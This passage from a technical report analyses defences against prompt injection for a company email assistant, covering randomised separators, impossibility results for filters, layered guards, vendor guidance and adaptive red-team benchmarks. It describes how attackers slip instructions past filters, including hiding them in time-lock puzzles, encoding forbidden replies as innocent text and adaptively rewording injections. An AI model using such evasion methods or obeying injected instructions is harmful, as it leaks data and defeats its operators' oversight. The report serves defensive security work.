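The certificate therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate from attacks they have tried. Their threat model excludes attackers who know the random seeds or adapt to the altered copies during a single run. But an adaptive attacker can do without both by practising against their own random changes until they find a text that survives them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that adaptive attacks with a substitute model are possible in theory, and report that PAIR, an attack that rewrites its request in ordinary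 language, already requires a higher $k$ than the odd-character attack does.

This weakness is serious for the email assistant because a polite request for the price list stays readable with one character in ten changed. The changes would also corrupt order numbers and dates in legitimate mail. SmoothLLM's formula may still be correct for a brittle attack string, but an attacker has no reason to use one.

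### Randomised separators

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) uses secret randomness to defend against prompt injection. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) observe in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* that developers often put fixed markers around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the markers. To prevent this, PPA draws a new pair of markers, or separators, from a list for each request.

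Let $n$ be the number of pairs on the list. An attacker who knows the list guesses the right pair with probability $1/n$, and the calculation assumes that a correct guess always succeeds. A wrong guess may also succeed, because the model may follow the injected instruction anyway. If $\bar P$ is the average probability of that, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P_w = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

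With 100 pairs and $\bar P = 5\%$, this gives 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and $\bar P = 1\%$, it gives 1.099%.

The $1/n$ term comes from the guard's own random draw, so it holds for any attacker who makes one guess without knowing the result. $\bar P$ is only a rate measured in tests with variants of 20 strong attacks. In the first example, $\bar P$ makes up more than four fifths of the total, and the total can't fall below $\bar P$ however long the list becomes.

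An adaptive attacker can increase both terms. An email can contain more than one guess, so knowing the list helps the attacker more than the formula implies. The attacker can also ignore the separators and write an instruction that the model follows despite the markers. $\bar P$ then depends on how persuasive the text is and how the model responds to it, neither of which the random draw affects.

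The paper's own results show that a bound on $\bar P$ may not hold for another model. For the 84 separators that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues selected, with their average of at most 5%, the formula gives a $\bar P$ of at most about 6.1%. In tests with 1,200 attack samples, the attack success rate was 1.83% on GPT-3.5, 1.92% on GPT-4 and 4.28% on DeepSeek-V3, but 8.17% on Llama 3. The samples were fixed beforehand, so an attacker who adapted to PPA would probably do better on all four models.

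A specification can rely only on the part of PPA's guarantee that says an attacker who gets one guess picks the right separator with probability at most $1/n$. PPA's design does not bound the probability that the model obeys the attacker. It may still be worth using, since it takes only about 0.06 milliseconds per request.

### The cryptographic standard

The guessing problem in PPA is easy to fix. The guard can generate a fresh random 128-bit string for each request instead of using a list. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ such strings, so an attacker who makes a billion billion guesses at the string succeeds with probability of about $3\times10^{-21}$. Each additional bit halves this probability and adds almost no overhead for the defender.

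Cryptographers require this kind of bound. They give a system a security parameter $\lambda$, such as the length of its key, and call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every positive constant $c$ as $\lambda$ grows. A system is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power succeeds with at most negligible probability, or gains at most a negligible advantage over guessing. This includes attackers who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

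No amount of testing could support such a claim, so cryptographers rely on proofs. They typically show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that has had no known fast solution despite decades of study. The guarantee fails if the problem turns out to be easy, but the assumption that it is hard is explicit and concerns a fixed problem instead of a list of attacks that someone happened to try.

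A negligible probability also stays negligible over any feasible number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a language model, nobody has found a parameter like key length that makes the probability of obeying injected instructions negligible, or a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve first. Villa and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as cryptographers do, but their definition doesn't show that the advantage is small for any real model.

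The parts of a guard that don't depend on the model can still meet the cryptographic standard. If the software signs each employee's approval together with the exact message, an attacker without the key has only a negligible probability of forging an approval. Engineers treat such a check as deterministic, even though someone could in principle guess the key.

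## Choosing the form of guarantee for each event

Software can check a signature without judging what the signed text means. But detecting many of the events a company worries about requires that judgement, and two theoretical results limit what a filter can guarantee about them.

### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter on incoming text can fail if it is much faster than the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. The standard version, from 1996, asks for

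$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and taking the remainder on division by $n$, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the $t$ squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=5$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 16. So does $2^{24}$, because 1,024 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40. If $t$ were a billion, the creator's exponent would still be below 40. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from $n$.

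Applied to email, the attack in the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts an instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent emails normally uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies the disguised puzzle instead, and the program writes an ordinary email.
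3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell this email from an innocent one, it would have learned something about the solution faster than the puzzle allows.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that innocent emails vary enough for a puzzle to be hidden in them, so it doesn't apply to a form with only six possible answers.

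The theorem requires the filter to be much faster than the model. In the formal statement, the model's running time is roughly proportional to $t$, while the filter's must grow more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, defends the assumption by noting that guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. But a filter that takes a tenth of the model's running time is outside the theorem as stated.

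The theorem's most important limit is that its proof constructs the model under attack. Starting from any model, Ball and colleagues build another that behaves identically on almost all innocent text but also looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. The list of harmful instructions it might find is built in. Nobody has shown that a commercial model does anything like this. In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one exception is enough to show that a filter fails. This is a good answer for a regulator, but the company with the email assistant has chosen its model and only needs a filter that works for that one.

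Their experiments are more relevant to the company. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two filters from 2024, then disguised the prompts so that reading them took some computation. The share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. ShieldGemma, which had already let 79% through, changed less. So the gap in computing power matters in practice, although the experiments didn't use a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes well beyond both the theorem and the experiments.

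A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. For it, Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the measure of harm, so that only something that can solve the puzzle can recognise the harm. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

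That exception covers a good part of what the email assistant needs. The monitor that keeps the price list from outsiders only compares addresses, so how well the attacker hid the instruction doesn't matter. Neither theorem covers filters with access to the model's internals, and the theorem on incoming text also doesn't cover input filters with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model. This objection is weaker for prompt injection, because the company can use a second copy of the same model, without tools, as the filter. An injected instruction can't cause any action there, though running the second copy would roughly double the computing bill.

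### Undecidable programs and coded replies

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier argument that doesn't depend on speed. It starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which is about what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Language models can read and write programs, so no filter can always determine whether a program in an email or a reply would do something forbidden.

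The result is weaker than it sounds. Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not technically apply" to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A company can still block every attachment that contains code, but it will block harmless ones too.

Their second result covers texts of limited length. If a filter forbids some replies because of their meaning and allows others, a reversible encoding can turn any forbidden reply into an allowed one. For example, "Tuesday works" could stand for a reset code if the model and the recipient share the right encoding. If the filter must also block every text that some recipient could decode into a forbidden one, it has to block "Tuesday works" and, by the same reasoning, every other text, and the only alternative is to allow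 everything.

The argument holds only if the model can apply the code and the filter doesn't know which code the recipient has. Both conditions are plausible for the email assistant, because an attacker can put the code in the injected instruction. But the requirement is very strict, because it covers any reply that could be a coded secret, even if it isn't one. In practice, the result means that a filter can't guarantee confidentiality by checking what replies mean.

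Glukhov and colleagues suggest checking form instead of meaning, and in the strictest case allowing only replies from a list approved in advance. The assistant's standard reply about delivery dates is close to this. They warn that an attacker can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces. A customer allowed to ask for one price could ask for a different one every day until they have the whole price list, so a rule on single messages may need a second rule on what a customer can learn in total.

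### The decision procedure

The company can choose the form of guarantee for each event by working through these steps:

1. **Can the event be a rule on an action that software observes?** "A message goes to an address that is not on the document's list" can be. "The reply is misleading" can't. A redesign may change the answer, for instance by giving delivery dates their own field.
2. **Can the assistant still do its job under that rule?** The company should try the rule on a few weeks of ordinary work. If the rule exists and the work gets done, the specification should contain a deterministic rule.
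3. **If there is no workable rule, can the company undo the harm?** If so, a probabilistic bound is enough, provided that tests support a rate the company can live with.
4. **If it can't undo the harm, or the tests don't support the bound, can a person judge the action?** The person needs to see what would be wrong with it and must get few enough requests to read each one. If both conditions hold, the specification should require approval of the exact action. Otherwise the company should remove the capability.

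For the first step, David C relays a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer may receive the dates of their own orders, so an assistant that has read the customer's email may look up those orders and nothing else. The company already knows what each customer is entitled to, so it doesn't have to guess what an attacker might ask for.

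The third step depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. A deleted file is recoverable only if a backup exists that the agent couldn't also delete. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance that calls for keeping backups in storage the agent's credentials can't access, and for automatically suspending an agent when it crosses a threshold. These measures can move an event from the fourth step to the third.

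David C also concludes that removal may be necessary. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all other measures, it may not be a good use of a language model.

### The email assistant, action by action

The table applies the procedure to the assistant's actions. Some of them appear twice because they can cause two different events.

| Action | Event | Workable rule? | Can the company undo it? | Form |
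|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal documents | While handling a customer's email, the assistant opens a document that the customer may not receive | Yes, since answers need only that customer's orders | Not needed | Deterministic rule |
| Send the standard reply on delivery dates | The address is not the one on file, or the date is not in the schedule | Yes | Not needed | Deterministic rule |
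| Send the standard reply on delivery dates | The reply concerns the wrong one of the customer's orders | No, because choosing the order means interpreting the email | Yes, with a correction | Probabilistic bound |
| Send a reply in free text | The reply makes a promise that the company did not intend | No | Often not | Approval of the exact message |
| Send a document to an outside address | The recipient is not on the document's list | Yes, apart from a few exceptions | No | Deterministic rule, with approval for exceptions |
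| Write to the whole customer list | Customers receive a message that the company did not intend | No | No | Removal |
| Save a note for later tasks | Text from an outsider returns as a trusted instruction | Yes, if the note keeps its untrusted label | Not needed | Deterministic rule |
| Show an employee a summary | Displaying it loads something from an outside address | Yes | Not needed | Deterministic rule |
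| Show an employee a summary | The amount, due date or account number is wrong | No, in free text | Yes, until someone acts on it | Probabilistic bound |

The free-text reply is the hardest case. The rule on recipients and documents still prevents it from leaking the price list, but no rule can recognise an unintended discount. The obvious solution is to have a person approve the text. Microsoft (2025) describes this as a defence against indirect injection in Outlook, where Copilot drafts a message and the user has to approve and send it. This works for an employee who asked for one reply and cares about it, but an employee with 200 drafts to get through in a morning will probably approve most of them unread. With a limit of ten approvals a day, the company should use the standard reply wherever it fits, keep the approvals for the few messages that need free text, and let staff write the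 rest.

The cost calculation already justified requiring approval for every email to the whole customer list. Removing the ability to send such emails is better, because people often approve what they should refuse, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, and one wrongly approved email would reach every customer. The company would also lose very little, since it might write to all its customers once a month and already has mailing software for that.

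The company has to state what error rate it accepts for the summary. Five attacks a day make 1,825 a year, so a bound of 2% per attack would allow about 37 distorted summaries a year. That is tolerable if staff confirm new bank details by phone, but hardly so if they pay invoices straight from the summary. The form of the guarantee therefore depends on how staff use the summary as well as on the assistant.

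### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

The rule on searches prevents some legitimate work. For example, an employee may want to know whether a supplier's offer fits the department's budget. To answer, the assistant has to read both the supplier's email and a budget that the supplier must not see. The company can allow this task if it takes something else away from the assistant.

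An agent can leak data to a stranger when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta. *Agentic security*, a post by an executive at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends designs in which no single component has all three. Attacks that steal data need all three, so removing any one prevents them, and the company deploying the agent can choose which one each task can do without.

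| Task | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's question | Only what that customer may receive | Yes | Yes |
| Compare a supplier's offer with the budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send a partner a report that an employee has written | Yes | No | Yes |

The software has to set these limits before the assistant reads anything, and start each task in a fresh context. Outward communication includes every way data can leave, so the second task must not display images from outside addresses either. The separation also fails if tasks pass text to one another freely. For example, if the first task saves a customer's email as a note and the third task reads that note, the third task is exposed to untrusted content.

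The rule covers only leaks. An agent with no private data and no way to send anything can still delete files or give an employee a false due date. Help Net Security notes that injection is a problem even for a chatbot without tools. The company should therefore use the rule as a quick check on designs that would otherwise leak, and still follow the decision procedure for every other event.

### What two layers add up to

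A company that can't find a good enough filter may buy two. If each misses 5% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and expect the pair to miss 0.25%. This is correct only if the failures are independent. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the failures, the share of attacks that both layers miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If each layer misses 5% of attacks, the joint miss rate is $0.25\% + 4.75\%\times\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.1 almost triples the rate, from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and if the same payloads get past both layers, it is 5%. At 1,825 attacks a year, independent layers would let through about five, and perfectly correlated ones about 91.

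The correlation is hard to estimate in advance. It is easier to measure how often the second layer misses attacks that the first has missed. Ball and colleagues did this by using the same filter on a model's input and then on its output. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the jailbreaks on input, and 59% to 67% of those also got past it on output, depending on the model that answered. The joint miss rate was therefore 20% to 23%. For ShieldGemma, the joint rate was 66% to 71%. Some of the outputs that passed may have been harmless, and the paper doesn't report how often the output filter misses attacks on its own, so the correlation remains unknown. But a second pass with the same filter still left a large share of the attacks unblocked.

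The multiplication is meaningless against an attacker who adapts. The 5% is an average over some collection of attacks, and such an attacker can pick a payload that gets past both layers every time, if one exists. In EchoLeak, a single email got past both an input classifier and an output filter.

Adding a second filter also changes the number of false alarms. Suppose each filter flags 1% of legitimate mail. If the company blocks emails that either filter flags, it blocks between 500 and 1,000 legitimate emails a day, depending on how much the two overlap. If it blocks only emails that both flag, it blocks at most 500 legitimate ones, and only about five if the filters' errors are independent, but the share of missed attacks rises from 5% to as much as 10%. A second filter can reduce one kind of error, but the other stays the same or gets worse.

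Layers that check different things are less likely to fail together. Wording that gets an email past a filter that reads it doesn't help an attacker get past a monitor that looks up the recipient. The company shouldn't multiply the miss rates here either, because if the assumptions behind the monitor hold, the miss rate for documents sent to the wrong address is zero, whatever the filter does. The filter is useful for events that the monitor doesn't cover, and as a backup if someone has put a wrong address on a document's list.

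### Where companies and public bodies stand

The strictest position is that only enforcement outside the model counts as a control. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists take this position in guidance that Help Net Security reported in September 2026, writing that "the model is never the control." They want a policy engine to check every tool call and refuse any call that no rule allows, and a person to decide on high-impact actions regardless of the system's confidence.

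A policy engine can't judge an action that is permitted but wrong, such as a polite reply promising an unintended discount. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises a response to a US government request for information in 2026, AWS calls deterministic controls the starting point. It adds classifiers inside the agent's loop, and it sells both these and the policy engine. It also expects that specialised AI agents might one day replace some of the fixed rules. For actions with serious consequences, AWS relies on human approval, but warns that people approve by reflex when they get too many requests. This answers the objection reasonably well, but it gives up the claim that outside enforcement is the only control.

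AWS suggests recording what the agent recommended and what the person decided, then dropping prior approval for types of operation where the two keep agreeing. This advice needs care when the threat is injection. A long record of agreement on ordinary mail shows that the assistant is competent, but it is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves under attack, because the record may contain almost no attacks. A patient attacker can also wait until the approvals stop. AWS does say that some boundaries will probably have to stay permanently.

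Google and Microsoft combine rules with measures that work only some of the time. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan outside content before the planning model reads it, and further checks look for signs of injection while the model works. Because no detector catches everything, fixed rules then restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send data to. A separate agent compares each consequential action with the user's request and asks for confirmation if the stakes are high.

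Microsoft sorts its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. It prefers deterministic defences but says they aren't always available, since nobody knows how to detect injections deterministically. It attributes the uncertainty of probabilistic defences to randomness in the system, but this is only part of the explanation, because a classifier that always gives an email the same score can still be wrong about it. After a researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through image links, Microsoft blocked that route with a rule instead of relying on detecting the emails that exploited it.

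A long list of layers can look safer than it is. Several of Google's layers are language models that read text an attacker may have influenced, so one well-written email could mislead more than one of them. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists false positives, delay and complexity among the drawbacks. Google says it builds each layer on the assumption that another may fail, and that it tests the whole system together. This is the right test, but Google's post gives no success rates, so a customer can't derive a bound from it. A customer can instead rely on the rules, as far as Google and Microsoft disclose them.

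David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI both hold that the risk of prompt injection can be reduced but not removed. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it and look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk. He would focus mostly on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may show up before one succeeds.

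A fixed rule can prevent a particular event. An assistant with no way to send documents, for example, won't send any. Taken literally, then, "it can't be removed" is too pessimistic. But David C's claim is about the model's confusion between data and instructions, and he recommends such rules for containing it. His claim is compatible with a guarantee about the event, as long as the specification keeps the event separate from the injection. The company can promise that the price list won't go to an address outside its list, but not that the model will never try to send it there.

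OpenAI draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same premise. It launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and said two months later that the browser's agent mode expands the attack surface, as Fortune reported. But it expects a fast cycle of finding and fixing attacks to keep reducing the real-world risk, according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to search for working attacks before criminals find them. When the automated attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

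This relies heavily on better-trained models, and the obvious objection is that such models have still fallen for attacks. On the ART benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, succeeded far less often in a single attempt than within ten. The Decoder probably misread the ten-attempt rate when it reported, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, that the model fell for targeted attacks "more than three times out of ten attempts". Newer models do much better against fixed attacks, but Gemini 4 Argon still failed in about a third of scenarios against a copy of itself that kept attacking. Training on each new attack doesn't show how the model will respond to the next one, so it can support a probabilistic bound for tested attackers but not a rule without exceptions.

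Still, a well-trained model protects against events that no outside rule can express, and it does so without a queue of false alarms. Ball and colleagues argue that if filters outside the model can always miss something, the judgement about what is harmful has to be part of the model's intelligence. Their theorems support the premise, at least for the models they construct, but don't show that training can produce reliable judgement. Even a model with reliable judgement could occasionally obey a well-disguised email. The company has little besides the model and its employees to protect it against the distorted summary and the unintended promise, so it should choose the most resistant model it can afford. For the price list, it should assume that the model will obey the attacker and rely on the monitor to refuse the message.

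## Testing the guard against its specification

The email assistant's specification now contains fixed rules, probabilistic bounds, approvals and one removed capability. A single score on a public benchmark can't show whether the guard meets any of these requirements. Before measuring, the company should freeze the specification, derive a test from each clause and decide what the attacker can do. It also has to choose the pass mark before it sees any results.

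### Freezing the specification

Before the first test, the company stores an exact copy of everything that could change the result. For the assistant, this includes the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the guard's code and thresholds, the lists of who may receive each document, both adversary statements, and the program that decides whether a security event has occurred.

Even a benchmark's name can be ambiguous. Narisetty and colleagues report 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, while *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports 949 in version 1.2.1. *PIDS-Bench* avoids this problem with a manifest that fixes how many examples come from each source.

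The scoring rule also needs to be set before testing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores attacks on AgentDojo under a strict rule and a relaxed one. Under the strict rule, an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right parameters. The relaxed rule also counts attempts with wrong or missing parameters. Both rules are defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can always report the lower attack success rate.

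### One test per clause

The table derives tests from some of the assistant's clauses.

| Clause | Test | The guard fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Documents go only to addresses on their lists | A script replaces the model, opens each document and requests every forbidden message | One message gets out |
| Notes keep their untrusted label | Save a note from an outside email, then read it in a new task | The label is missing or wrong once |
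| Summaries give the right amount, due date and account number | Attack paired emails, with and without an injected passage | The upper bound on the error rate exceeds 2% |
| Free-text replies need approval of the exact message | Change one word after the employee approves | The changed message gets out |
| Employees catch bad drafts | Mix bad drafts into an employee's normal queue | They approve more than the agreed share |
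| The assistant can't write to the whole customer list | Try it with the assistant's own credentials | The mail server accepts the message |

The first test uses a script because a real model might happen to ignore the injection, which would hide a hole in the monitor.

The assumptions behind each fixed rule also need testing. For example, the tester can put an image hosted on an outside server into a summary and check whether the employee's mail program contacts that server.

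### What a planted secret can prove

Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations of a chatbot with secrets in its system prompt. One had no defence. Six used a single measure: security rules in the prompt, the same rules repeated at the end (a "sandwich"), delimiters, a ranking of the system prompt above the user, an input filter, or an output filter. The last two combined all the measures, with and without the output filter. Only the two configurations with the output filter never leaked. In a stress test, each of these leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six such runs make 30,000.

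This result is weaker evidence about other secrets than one might expect from the number of attacks. The filter and the scoring program both look for literal strings, so they miss the same altered leaks. The clean result therefore mostly confirms that the filter's code works, and another 10,000 attacks would add little.

The planted secrets were also unusually easy to recognise, because each was a unique string that the developers knew in advance. The email assistant's price list has no such string, and a reply could reveal a price by saying that a product costs "a little under forty euros". Deep and colleagues tested only direct injection, and they don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked.

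Planted secrets can still prove that a leak happened and identify the document it came from. The tester can put a different string into each unreleased document and search for those strings in everything that leaves the system, including attachments and web addresses. To find information leaked in altered form, the tester also needs the paired runs described earlier.

### Fixing the attacker's knowledge and budget

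Fixed sets of attacks no longer separate strong guards from weak ones. AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with injected ones and checks the agent's actions with program code (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0% with one simple guard, a language model that removes the suspicious parts of each tool result.

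They then attacked the same guard in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios in its Slack suite, a group of office-chat tasks. Templates that disguise the injection as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5%. A language model that had information about the guard and revised its attacks over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%.

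*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar gap for an attacker who doesn't know which guard is in place and learns only how often each injection works. With the agent running on GPT-4o-mini, six rounds of revision raised the attacker's success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0%. Passing a static benchmark therefore doesn't show that a guard is good, although failing one can be enough to rule it out.

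Calling a test "adaptive" doesn't show how thorough it is, because researchers use the word differently. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some use it for attackers who know the defence and others for attackers who revise after each attempt. A thorough test needs an attacker who does both, but few tests have one.

| Test | Attacker knows the guard | Attacker revises | Budget |
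|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | Yes | No | One handwritten template |
| Ma and colleagues | Only the general types of guard | Yes | 6 rounds per injection target |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, third stage | Yes | Yes | 10 rounds |
| He and colleagues | No instructions specific to PIPETTE | Yes | About 250 tries per scenario |

The number of tries is comparable between tests only if the same model writes the attacks. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write theirs, while He and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion parameters. The company's test plan should therefore specify the attacking model as well as the attacker's knowledge, feedback and number of tries.

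The plan also has to specify the tasks, because some requests are easier to attack than others. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves for outside text to decide. Their attacks succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". "Answer this morning's questions" is closer to the second kind. A test that used only precise requests would make the assistant look safer than it is.

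### Measuring with the guard switched off

Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent shows why a test needs an undefended baseline. Their company's preprint has not been peer reviewed. They ran a small open model on three AgentDojo suites, three times in each condition. Utility here means the share of user tasks completed while an attack is present.

| Suite | Attack success: no guard | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility: no guard | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
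|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, Progent prevented most attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, though no single suite showed quite that combination. In banking, it stopped nine tenths of the attacks without reducing utility. In workspace, it halved utility and had no attacks to stop. Across the suites other than workspace, attack success fell from 38.7% to 6.4%.

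The adaptive attack was weak in the Slack suite, where it succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the request to get it past the model that updates Progent's rules also made the agent less likely to follow it. An attacker who knows both attacks would use whichever works better, and taking the higher success rate in each suite gives a mean of about 4.8%, not 2.6%.

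Ma and colleagues found that their attack succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a guard. When no attack was present, Progent lowered utility by at most 7 percentage points. The utility figures may not carry over to other installations, because they used the same small model to write Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o. Poorly written rules could block legitimate work.

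Zero successful attacks in the undefended condition can have several causes, and the tester should find out which applies. The agent may be unable to carry out the attacker's goal, which the tester can check by giving it the same goal as an ordinary request. In workspace, the agent managed three of the six goals this way, so inability can't explain the whole result. The agent may also stop to ask a question before acting. *Render Before Reading* reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt, but the model often put off financial actions because details were missing. For the main tests, the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification.

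### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Vendors like to report how many attacks a product has faced, but a large number of attacks may be a few tricks in many wordings. A study by He and colleagues examined this problem in training data. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They trained models to resist each collection of injections, then tested those models with three attacks that hadn't appeared in training. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique.

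The table gives the success rate of the best of the three test attacks on 40 tasks. The models learned either by reinforcement learning or by imitating recorded good behaviour.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, number collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
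| Llama-8B, number collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer but produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. This is little evidence that larger collections do harm, because each task counts for 2.5 percentage points and the gap exceeds two tasks only in the first comparison. PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the best results. The number of attacks evidently doesn't determine the quality of the defence.

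He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. They used one language model to describe how each attack redirects the agent, grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques, and had another model rate how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement.

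The same problem affects tests. If 3,000 test attacks are rewordings of five tricks, an error bound that treats them as independent trials will be far too low. The tester should sort the attacks by technique and report the success rate of each. *SoK* (2026) describes a corpus that is a useful starting point because it merges the attacks from 20 public datasets and labels some of them by technique. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered.

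### Utility and false alarms

PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, shows why the company has to measure utility both with and without attacks. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 63.9% of clean tasks with PromptGuard and 61.9% without it, so the filter did not seem to reduce utility. Under an attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages, only 0.24% of attacks succeeded with PromptGuard, but the agent completed 16.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.9% without any guard.

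The filter had removed the information the agent needed as well as the injection. An attacker could exploit this against an inbox assistant by adding a suspicious line to a shared document that employees rely on. The assistant would then fail at every task involving that document, without leaking anything or taking a forbidden action.

Utility under attack doesn't show whether the task was completed safely, because an agent can do what both the user and the attacker want in the same run. In one test by He and colleagues, a model trained with the SecOPD method completed the user's task in 92.5% of attacked scenarios, and the attack succeeded in 30%, so both happened in at least 22.5%. The specification should also set a minimum for safe completion, the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the task without the security event occurring.

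Scoring errors can distort all these figures. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the injected text replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have succeeded. Another task counted as failed if the agent sent the right message and then a second one. After they corrected such errors, the measured utility of an undefended GPT-4o agent under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench had forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Testers should therefore read a sample of both failures and successes by hand.

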